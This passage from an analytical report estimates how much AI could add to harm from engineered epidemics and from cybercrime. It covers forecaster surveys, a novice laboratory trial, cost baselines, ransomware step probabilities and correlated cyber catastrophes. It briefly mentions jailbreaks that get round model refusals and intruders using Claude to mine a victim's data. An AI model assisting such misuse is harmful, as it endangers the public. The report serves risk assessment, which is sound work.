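Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. In the central scenario, their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is only modest support for Righetti's estimates, because the reviewers had seen them in a draft, and Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Reviewers differed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

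The model covers one route to harm. It leaves out states, larger groups, accidents and diseases that do not spread between people, so Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

### A tenfold error in one term

An error in any one term passes straight into the answer. Suppose that Righetti's estimates of how many people would try are ten times too low or ten times too high:

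central estimate: 0.00767 releases a year × 0.2 × 2.5 million ≈ 3,800 deaths a year

ten times as many attempts: 0.0767 × 0.2 × 2.5 million ≈ 38,000 deaths a year

a tenth as many attempts: 0.000767 × 0.2 × 2.5 million ≈ 380 deaths a year

An error of this size is quite possible. Righetti's 90% range for the biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people per year, a factor of ten in each direction. As in Programme B, it would take a long time to correct the mistake from experience. Thirty years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.5 times as likely if the yearly risk were 0.15% as if it were 1.5%.

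Errors in different terms can partly cancel. If two independent terms are each uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and both follow log-normal distributions, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 26 either way, rather than 100. But each uncertain term still widens the range. The reviewers' estimates spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for deaths.

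The model is more useful for judging whether AI makes the risk much worse than for judging whether it adds a thousand deaths a year or a hundred thousand. If Righetti has underestimated willingness tenfold both with and without AI, then AI still multiplies the risk by about seven, but it adds ten times as many deaths as the model estimates.

### Asking forecasters directly

Another method is to ask people for the final probability directly, letting them weigh the evidence as they see fit. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. The institute asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would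 change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Some other AI abilities raised the estimate by about as much.

The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if governments also imposed safeguards. The most capable models would need closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk.

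This probability alone does not give the expected number of deaths, because the question sets only a minimum death toll. At 0.3%, the expected toll is at least 300 deaths a year, and it could be far higher if such epidemics tend to kill millions. The forecasts are also not independent of Righetti's model, because Righetti estimated several of its terms using answers from the same 68 people. A rough match between the two should therefore not add much confidence to either.

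Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in this study, but an earlier tournament had found a wide gap between them. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median biorisk expert put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 3%, compared with 0.8% for superforecasters. For human extinction, experts gave 1% and superforecasters 0.01%. The groups nearly agreed on catastrophes from natural pathogens, which have a historical record, with experts at 0.85% and superforecasters at 1%.

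Most people in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already had. Someone who thinks an ability is years away may take its early arrival as a sign that AI is advancing quickly in every respect, and raise the forecast for that reason, so the experts' estimate should not necessarily now be 1.5%. A later survey, which began after o3 had passed the test, gives some evidence against the higher figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

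### A trial with 153 novices

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objected to the evidence behind such estimates. It reviewed research on two ways AI might increase the risk: language models could provide information and help with planning, and specialised biological tools could help to make something new. It judged the existing studies to be early-stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. That judgement was fair at the time, because most public studies with human participants had tested whether AI helped people to find information or write plans, and the few conducted in a laboratory were small or short.

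Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks, and nobody taught them the techniques. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

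Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On the cell task alone, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. In an analysis planned only after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

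Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Forecasters had also expected more. The 77 people in the survey by Parry and colleagues gave median predictions of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. So they thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, presumably because AI would leave many other obstacles in place.

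### What the null result leaves open

The trial's success counts give an approximate 95% interval for the effect of AI on completing the three tasks, from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 7. This excludes the ten-point gain in Righetti's central scenario. The comparison is loose, because Righetti's condition concerns a complete influenza protocol over three months. Still, it seems unlikely that mid-2025 models gave ordinary novices the help that the scenario requires.

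Smaller gains could easily have gone undetected. Suppose AI makes no difference to 99 novices in 100 but guarantees success for the hundredth, who would otherwise certainly fail. The chance that a group of 77 contains no such person is 0.99⁷⁷, or 46%, and one or two extra successes would look like luck. But 20 million graduates would include 200,000 such people. In Righetti's model, this would double the number of graduates who could make the virus and raise the total risk by about a fifth. If AI instead made graduates 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in the pooled estimate, the total risk would rise by about 8%. At the estimate's upper limit of 2.6 times, it would rise by about a third.

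Hong and colleagues checked whether AI helped some kinds of people more than others, and found no sign that it did. They could check this only for the cell task, because too few people completed the others.

The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques, so it provides no evidence about biologists with doctorates, who account for most of the risk without AI in Righetti's model. If AI doubled their success rate and helped nobody else, the total risk would rise by about three-quarters. Each participant had about 156 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, but in the model most of the graduates' chance of success comes from those who would keep going for at least six months. An attacker could spend that time learning to use AI well. In the trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to an AI model, although heavier users did no better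 on the cell task.

The trial was also easier than an attacker's work would be in other ways. Participants had a laboratory and materials, the tasks were separate, and some were simpler than the real ones. Success in the trial therefore doesn't show that someone could carry out a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because AI and people's skill in using it are improving. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025. Forecasters in the follow-up survey expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a success rate of 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. However, people in the earlier study had badly underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists.

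### Why one team gave no number

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to set common thresholds for AI companies. They gave figures for cybercrime but not for biology, because they wanted a minimum standard that an outside auditor could check and concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too limited to support one. For biology, they use their formula only to identify what is missing. Murray and colleagues had already expected the evidence to be insufficient.

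Righetti rates the evidence as good for the number of people with the means and for the severity of epidemics, moderate for the practical obstacles, and poor for laboratory success, willingness to try and the chance that a release starts an epidemic. The risk estimate depends directly on the last three. A company that wanted to stay below a risk limit could choose a low value for any of them, and an auditor would have little basis for objecting.

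Anterola and colleagues' figures for cybercrime are not firmly grounded either, as the researchers describe their inputs as illustrative assumptions. But they can start from an estimate of what cybercrime already costs and use tests in which AI systems attack a simulated company network from start to finish. Biology has no equivalent estimate. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a start on an equivalent test, but it covers only some of the steps.

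Righetti's estimate was meant to inform decisions about whether to release a model. A company making that decision will act on some view of the risk, and an explicit estimate with a wide range lets others see which assumptions matter. The same estimate would be a poor basis for a legal limit, because two honest analysts could reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Larger and longer trials could improve the estimates of laboratory success, and tests of how well DNA suppliers screen their orders could improve the estimates of practical obstacles. Righetti expects willingness to attack to be harder to estimate, since people who plan such attacks seldom announce it and the authorities may not disclose the plots they stop. Government agencies with access to secret information may be able to narrow the range, but outsiders would struggle to check their figures.

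## Estimating accumulated harm from cybercrime and fraud

Cybercrime harms millions of people every year, so researchers can measure past harm and then ask how much AI adds to it. They first have to agree on the size of that harm, and published estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year.

Some of the largest figures measure potential losses rather than harm that has occurred. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used three models to estimate the global cost of cyber risk and got $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the two lower figures ignore the likelihood of an attack, so they add up what firms could lose if every attack succeeded. The $10.1 trillion figure even includes a farm's cornfields among the assets exposed to attack. The highest figure is based on about 900 incidents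 serious enough to enter a commercial database, and assumes that every firm in a sector loses the same share of its revenue as the firms that were hit.

### The $500 billion baseline

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own from losses to businesses and public bodies, losses to individuals, and spending on defence. They estimate the losses from surveys, which reach victims who never report a crime. They count fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often commit fraud with personal data that someone else stole in a breach.

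The business figure comes from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the previous year, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost files. For these firms, the worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, that is about $726 each, which Lukosiute and colleagues scale up to the world:

$726 × 3 × 1.4 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

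The 3 allows for incidents other than the worst one, the 1.8 adds the public sector, and the 32 is the size of the world economy relative to the UK's. The rounded result is $200 billion.

The factor of 3 is a judgement. Firms that noticed any attack had about 20 a year on average. If only the worst one did any damage, the factor would be 1 and the total $59 billion. If all 20 were equally bad, the total would be $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues expect the true total to be nearer the low end, because the worst incident probably does much of the year's damage. Losses are also heavy-tailed across firms. Fewer than 80 of the businesses that gave cost data had 250 or more employees, and a few British firms have over 100,000, so the average could change a good deal depending on whether the sample included one of them.

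Market researchers estimate that the world spent between $155 billion and $244 billion on cybersecurity in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion and count half of it as the cost of defence. They leave out the other half because some of the money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes, though they don't know how much.

### Checking the consumer figure

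The figure for individuals starts from a survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, who asked roughly 10,000 American adults in 2020 about six crimes, including bank card fraud and goods that never arrived. Multiplying the share of respondents who were victims of each crime by their average loss, and adding the results, gives $49 per adult per year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of this. Only about 1.1% of respondents lost money that way, so more than three-quarters of the $49 comes from the answers of roughly 110 people.

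Since the survey covered only six crimes, Lukosiute and colleagues divide by the share of all cybercrime against individuals that the six make up. Their table lists this share as 14%, but the calculation printed in the same table divides by 30%. The two shares give very different results:

with 14%: $49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.14 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $444 billion

with 30%: $49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

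Here 1.25 adjusts for inflation since 2020, 267 million is the number of American adults, and 3.8 is the ratio of the world economy to the US economy. The table lists $240 billion, which matches neither result. The final estimate uses $200 billion, so the headline baseline is effectively based on the 30% figure.

Lukosiute and colleagues write that the six crimes fell from 30% of the total in 2019 to 14% in 2024, as investment scams involving cryptocurrency and other newer frauds grew. There is a case for using the 14% share. Their calculation holds the six crimes at their 2020 level, apart from inflation, so estimating all cybercrime in 2024 should mean dividing by the 2024 share. They also write that the 2024 data give a share close to 30% if every incident counts equally, but counting incidents is a doubtful way to scale up a sum of money, and they concede that counting dollars may be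 correct. An investment scam usually takes far more from its victim than an undelivered parcel does, so counting dollars would probably make the share smaller and the estimated total larger.

With $444 billion for individuals, the total baseline would be about $744 billion instead of $500 billion. That is still within Lukosiute and colleagues' 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The range is therefore a better guide than the central figure, which can rise by about half if one disputed ratio changes.

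### How much uplift would matter

Dividing a given amount of added harm by the baseline harm from cybercrime gives the proportional increase in cybercrime that AI would have to cause to add that much harm. Companies and lawmakers have used figures such as $100 billion and $1 billion as severity thresholds.

| Harm added per year | Uplift needed if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
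|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Lukosiute and colleagues consider 20% a fairly modest increase, which criminals could achieve by using AI to run existing kinds of attack more efficiently. The 0.2% increase in the bottom row is so small that almost any tool popular with criminals might produce it. A threshold of $1 billion a year would therefore barely separate dangerous models from ordinary ones, unless someone could measure uplift very precisely.

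They leave the size of the uplift to later research. Two other groups have tried to estimate it, one by modelling particular attacks in detail and the other by dividing up the global total.

### Nine models of particular attacks

SaferAI, the research organisation where Murray and colleagues developed their method, applied it to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The attacks range from an amateur altering a supplier's invoice to a leading state's hackers stealing missile designs. Two involve sabotaging electricity networks, where most of the harm would come from one event. The model for each kind of attack multiplies the number of attackers by the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

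In one example of ransomware against small firms, about ten criminals break into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application. They copy the firm's data, encrypt its files, and demand money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private.

Even the number of attempts is hard to estimate. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If about 3,000 people carry out such attacks, each would have to make some 500 attempts a day, so the count presumably includes many automated scans and phishing emails. SaferAI counts only attempts to exploit a flaw, and it estimated a group's yearly attempts in three ways: 150 from the work ten people can do, 350 from the number of known successes, and 400 from the income a group needs to keep going. It settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

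To succeed, the group has to get through every step of the attack. Anterola and colleagues reproduce SaferAI's estimates for the main steps:

| Step | Chance of success, given success so far |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 0.60 |
| Running malicious code | 0.50 |
| Gaining higher access rights | 0.70 |
| Moving to other machines | 0.65 |
| Gathering valuable data | 0.90 |
| Copying the data out | 0.85 |
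| Encrypting the files | 0.80 |
| All seven | 0.084 |

SaferAI assumes that about 200 groups of this size exist, which gives a baseline of

200 groups × 200 attempts × 0.084 ≈ 3,400 successful attacks a year

The estimate of 3,400 attacks a year seems a reasonable order of magnitude. One tracker counted about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first three months of 2025, or 10,000 a year at that pace. That count included attackers and victims of every size. Multiplying 3,400 by the average damage per attack gives the expected annual harm without AI.

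To estimate uplift, SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete a given test task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons and then answered again. SaferAI then combined the answers using repeated random draws, as Righetti did in the epidemic model.

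Small gains compound quickly in a model like this. Suppose AI makes each of the seven steps a tenth more likely to succeed. The chance of overall success then nearly doubles, from 8.4% to 16.3%, because 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack also rise by a tenth, the yearly harm becomes 2.6 times as large. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who slightly overestimates every factor will greatly overestimate the total.

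The nine experts worked only on this model, which required up to 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts with different backgrounds. SaferAI compared the two methods on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, these differences made the humans' estimate of the total uplift more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate in some cases. If the humans are right, the other eight models probably understate the uplift, perhaps by a lot.

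The AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine models, most of all for invoice fraud by amateurs. They seemed to reduce it in the other two, which covered ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the harm from a typical attack stays the same. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the method.

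These results are also out of date. The AI that SaferAI modeled as "current" could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks, but by July 2026 the best score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. On that test, today's systems are closer to SaferAI's other case, in which AI can do every task and the estimated harm is considerably higher.

SaferAI doesn't add its nine results together. Each model covers a narrowly defined attack, and it would take many more of them to cover cybercrime as a whole.

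### The $67.9 billion calculation

Anterola and colleagues instead start with the $500 billion baseline, divide it among ten types of attack, and assign each type a number of attempts, a success rate and a loss per success. They then ask what would happen if a public service gave anyone access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 tries.

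For phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords, the calculation is:

without AI: 80 million attempts × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion

added by AI: 16 million attempts × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

AI is assumed to increase the number of attempts by a fifth, with the extra attempts succeeding slightly more often. The table gives the same figures for every type of attack and combines the four that require the most skill in one row.

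| Type of attack | Harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Invoice fraud and similar deception | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
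| Ransomware against large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Attacks that need elite skill | $90 billion | 2–5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The first four rows cover crimes by less skilled attackers and account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the added harm. Anterola and colleagues warn against treating this share as evidence that AI does most of its damage through petty crime, calling it "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". They chose the figures in the ten categories to sum to $500 billion, so if phishing were shown to cost half as much as they assume, another category would have to grow to make up the difference.

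The total also depends little on what the AI model can do. The simulated network attack affects only the two rows for large firms. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that completed the attack in 2 of 10 tries, the total is $55.9 billion. For a model that never completed it, the total would still be $49.9 billion, because the extra phishing, fraud and malware are assumptions that don't depend on test results. The 60% success rate is also open to question, because real companies have defenders and multiplying SaferAI's step probabilities gives 8.4% for a comparable attack. Anterola and colleagues leave this sevenfold gap unresolved. Using 8.4% in the two rows would lower the total to about $52 billion.

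However, Anterola and colleagues' central calculation leaves out some harm that their general formula would include. It applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, as if the criminals behind the existing 80 million phishing attempts never used AI. If their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would cost another $16 billion. Applying the higher rates to existing attempts for all six types of attack that AI makes more successful would add $96.5 billion, bringing the total to about $164 billion.

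### Who can use the model

The $67.9 billion figure applies to a public service. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues apply the multiplier described earlier, with a separate value for each type of attacker.

| Release condition | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
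| Public service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The estimate uses $1 billion a year as a reference point, a figure borrowed from a California law that applies it to single incidents. To keep the added harm below that amount, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what a public service gives them. The limit would be 7.4% with a $100 billion baseline and 0.7% with a $1 trillion baseline.

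Vetting users appears to keep the added harm well below $1 billion, but this depends on how much misuse Anterola and colleagues assume it would let through. They assume that the least skilled criminals would keep 0.1% of their access, since few could pass an identity check, and that state hackers posing as legitimate customers would keep 9%. They did not base these numbers on measurements and describe them as targets for an auditor to check. If vetting let through about three times as much misuse as they assume, the added harm would pass $1 billion. An auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the check, how often users defeat the model's refusals, and how easily criminals could take over a customer's account or steal the model.

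Their firmest conclusion is that a public service would cause more than $1 billion in harm anywhere in the baseline's range. This holds despite most of the objections above, since $52 billion and $164 billion are both far above that threshold. But it depends on the assumed number of extra attempts. If that number were about 70 times too high, the total would fall below $1 billion. This is unlikely, but no one has tested it.

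### What victims report

Victims' reports to the authorities are the most direct evidence of actual harm. In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about 3% of the $500 billion baseline. Most of the gap exists because the FBI's figure covers mainly American victims, leaves out those who never complain, and excludes spending on defence and most of the cost of repairs.

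Lukosiute and colleagues show that any correction for unreported cybercrime depends heavily on the assumed reporting rate. The centre's head estimated that only 10% to 12% of American victims filed a complaint in 2016. Multiplying the reported losses by 10 for missing complaints, and by 3.8 for the rest of the world, gives $631 billion. If victims reported 90% of cybercrime, which Lukosiute and colleagues regard as extreme, the estimate would fall to $70 billion.

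The 10% figure probably makes the total too high, because using it means assuming that people who don't report lose as much as people who do. About 256,000 of the complaints involved a loss, which averaged around $65,000. In the 2020 survey of American adults, the average loss was just under $1,000. The two sources cover different years and crimes, and the FBI also hears from businesses, but a gap this wide suggests that people are much more likely to report a large loss than a small one. Some reported losses are also temporary. The FBI freezes or recovers around 70% of the money in certain domestic payment frauds against businesses.

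Figures like these provide very little evidence about AI's part in the crime. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote the message, and the same fraud might have happened either way. Lukosiute and colleagues cite an attack that Anthropic described in November 2025, in which the intruders used Claude to search a victim's databases and rank what they found by its intelligence value. A case like this shows that AI can raise the harm per attack, but nobody can work out a yearly increase from it.

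### Why a rise caused by AI could stay hidden

In Programme A, the invented fraud programme described earlier, anyone with complete records would notice a 10% rise within a year. Real records are so incomplete that even a 20% rise, worth $100 billion, could go unnoticed.

Changes in reporting can produce the same pattern as changes in crime. If the share of victims who complain rose from 10% to 12%, perhaps after a publicity campaign, reported losses would rise by 20% without any increase in crime. Reported losses would stay the same if actual losses rose by 20% while that share fell from 12% to 10%.

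Surveys avoid that problem but are usually too small. About 6.9% of the firms in the UK survey suffered a bad outcome, which is around 150 of the 2,180. Suppose AI raised this share by a fifth, to 8.3%. If we treat each year's survey as a simple random sample, the difference between the two years would be about 1.7 times its standard error, short of the 1.96 that researchers normally require. Detecting a 2% rise in the share by that standard would take a survey of about 260,000 firms a year. The average loss is even harder to track than the number of victims, because a few enormous losses can move it.

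What people count as cybercrime also changes. When the crimes covered by a survey fall from 30% to 14% of the total in five years, repeating the same questions will miss most of the growth, but changing them makes the results hard to compare with earlier years. The baseline also includes about $100 billion spent on defence. If firms bought more protection because they feared AI, the measured cost of cybercrime would rise even if criminals stole no more.

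A rise in total losses could have causes other than AI, such as more people buying cryptocurrency or a new gang becoming active. Researchers cannot observe what losses would have been without AI, so they cannot tell from the total how much of the rise AI caused.

Totals are still useful for ruling out extreme predictions. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and yearly estimates showed no effect, its makers would have good reason to revisit it. Totals are less useful for the most widely used thresholds, which correspond to increases of 20% or less.

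Lukosiute and colleagues therefore propose looking for evidence of AI use in the crimes themselves. Researchers would pick a representative set of attacks, weighted by how much harm each type does. They would then watch for signs such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour that fraud gangs use. A standing panel of security specialists and economists would periodically judge whether AI had raised the harm from any type of crime by, say, 20%.

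Such a panel would need judgement to interpret evidence about forced labour. Criminals may be forcing around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams, according to United Nations estimates cited by Lukosiute and colleagues. Gangs might hold fewer workers if AI could run scams more cheaply than they do, or want more if AI made each worker more productive. Fraud could rise in either case, so the panel could learn little from the number of workers alone. Estimates in dollars also leave out the workers' suffering.

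### What defenders gain

All the uplift figures so far describe what attackers gain, but AI also helps defenders filter phishing messages, find flaws and respond to intrusions. Anterola and colleagues note that AI agents have found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Whether such a discovery prevents or causes harm depends on who makes it and how quickly someone fixes the flaw. SaferAI left new defences out of its models because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues also leave defence out of their central estimate and accept that this probably makes the estimate too high.

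They then test how much defence could matter by reducing the added harm from less skilled attackers:

| Share of added low-skill harm that defenders prevent | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

They apply the reduction only to low-skill attacks because they believe defensive AI works best there. For instance, a large email provider sees millions of phishing messages and can spot patterns that no individual attacker can see. They base this on their own judgement and cite no measurements. Even if defenders stopped all of the added low-skill harm, the remaining $18.25 billion would be well over their $1 billion reference point.

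However, this test can't show AI reducing cybercrime overall, because it lets defenders prevent only the harm that AI adds. In practice, a better spam filter also blocks messages written by people. If AI-assisted defence prevented 12% of all losses, old and new, the $567.9 billion total would fall back to about $500 billion, with no net increase from AI. A 20% reduction would bring annual losses about $46 billion below their level before AI. Nobody has shown that defenders will do this well, but 12% is not implausible, and Lukosiute and colleagues accept that the net effect of AI could be positive.

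An average improvement could still leave many people worse off. Large companies and rich countries do most of the world's spending on cybersecurity, while small firms, hospitals, local governments and organisations in poorer countries often can't afford much. Suppose the well-protected and the poorly protected each bear half of all losses. If AI cut losses by a fifth in the first group and raised them by a fifth in the second, the yearly total would not change. An aggregate model would show no added harm, even though criminals would be taking more from the victims least able to recover. Detecting this would require separate loss estimates for each group, but the surveys behind the $500 billion come from only two rich countries.

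## Cyberattacks large enough to be catastrophes

A yearly total also does not show whether the losses came one at a time or all together. Most cybercrime harms its victims separately, but sometimes a single cause harms thousands of organisations on the same day.

Cyberattacks on this scale often exploit a flaw in shared software, because a worm can spread to every vulnerable system without further effort from the attacker. An attacker can also reach many victims through a common supplier. *The Economic Costs of Cyber Risk* (Nolan and Fixler, 2021) describes how Russian hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software firm, and used that access to reach US government agencies that were its customers.

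Failures can also cascade to firms that were not hacked. Barbosa, Chen and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) describe three ways this could happen in finance. People could lose confidence in their banks, a firm could stop providing a service that nobody else offers, or its failure could spread to the firms it deals with. In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the US arm of China's largest bank temporarily disrupted trading in US government bonds.

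### How shared causes widen the spread

Suppose that 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to a cyberattack. On average they lose $100 million a year between them. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

Now suppose that all the firms use the same program, and that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a flaw in it costs every one of them $1 million. To keep each firm's overall risk at 1%, we lower its risk from other attacks to about 0.9%. The average doesn't change:

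0.001 × $10 billion + 0.999 × $90.1 million ≈ $100 million

But the standard deviation rises to about $313 million, 31 times what it was. For n firms that each have a probability p of losing L, with a correlation of ρ between any two firms' losses, it is

L × √(n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Here ρ is only about 0.1, but with 10,000 firms the term in square brackets is almost 1,000.

No firm could detect the change from its own losses, because its risk is still 1%. In 999 years out of 1,000, the firms' total losses wouldn't reveal it either, because they would be about $90 million, slightly less than before. An insurer couldn't fix the problem by signing up more customers who use the same program. Adding customers shrinks the spread relative to the average when losses are independent, but with the shared flaw the spread stays at about three times the average.

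### Twenty-four catastrophes since 1998

Insurers use "catastrophe" for a widespread event that significantly affects their market. Most are fairly small, according to Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), and the United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) applies the term to cyber events that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and had a significant number of victims. The second condition excludes the breach at the credit agency Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion according to The Loop's *Surprising stats*, because the loss fell mainly on one company.

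Johansmeyer finds 24 such events between 1998 and 2024, which cost about $356 billion in total, or $13 billion a year. That total is less than the cost of a single year of cybercrime on the $500 billion baseline, and slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024. About 82% of the losses came before 2005. The worst year since 2009 was 2017, at $18 billion. Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb such losses and that governments should put more effort into recovering quickly, because they can't prevent every attack.

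Johansmeyer admits that the data are poor. Many of the estimates come from magazine articles and company blogs that list the worst viruses in history. Two worms, SoBig and MyDoom, account for 41% of the total. Halstead and Righetti, who studied worms for GovAI in July 2026, note that estimates of SoBig's cost presented at a 2003 congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer uses $37 billion, or $73 billion in 2025 dollars, a figure from a consultancy that did not explain its method and that critics accused of spreading fear.

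Some recent figures may be too low. Johansmeyer estimates that the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, cost $1.6 billion. That is roughly what Change Healthcare's parent company expected to lose, so the figure leaves out losses at the hospitals and pharmacies. If early losses are too high and recent ones too low, the decline since 2004 is less steep than it appears.

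The IMF's estimates, by contrast, are of losses to a single firm. Its researchers find that a typical cyber incident directly costs a firm about $0.5 million. *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (IMF, 2024) puts extreme losses at $2.5 billion, more than four times their size in 2017. It would take 40 losses of that size in a single event to reach $100 billion. Barbosa and colleagues found no cyber incident that had yet destabilised a whole financial system.

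### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within about two months, two states had used them in worms.

North Korea released WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a security researcher found and activated a kill switch in its code. Eling describes in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* how it crippled hospitals, banks and transport companies across 150 countries.

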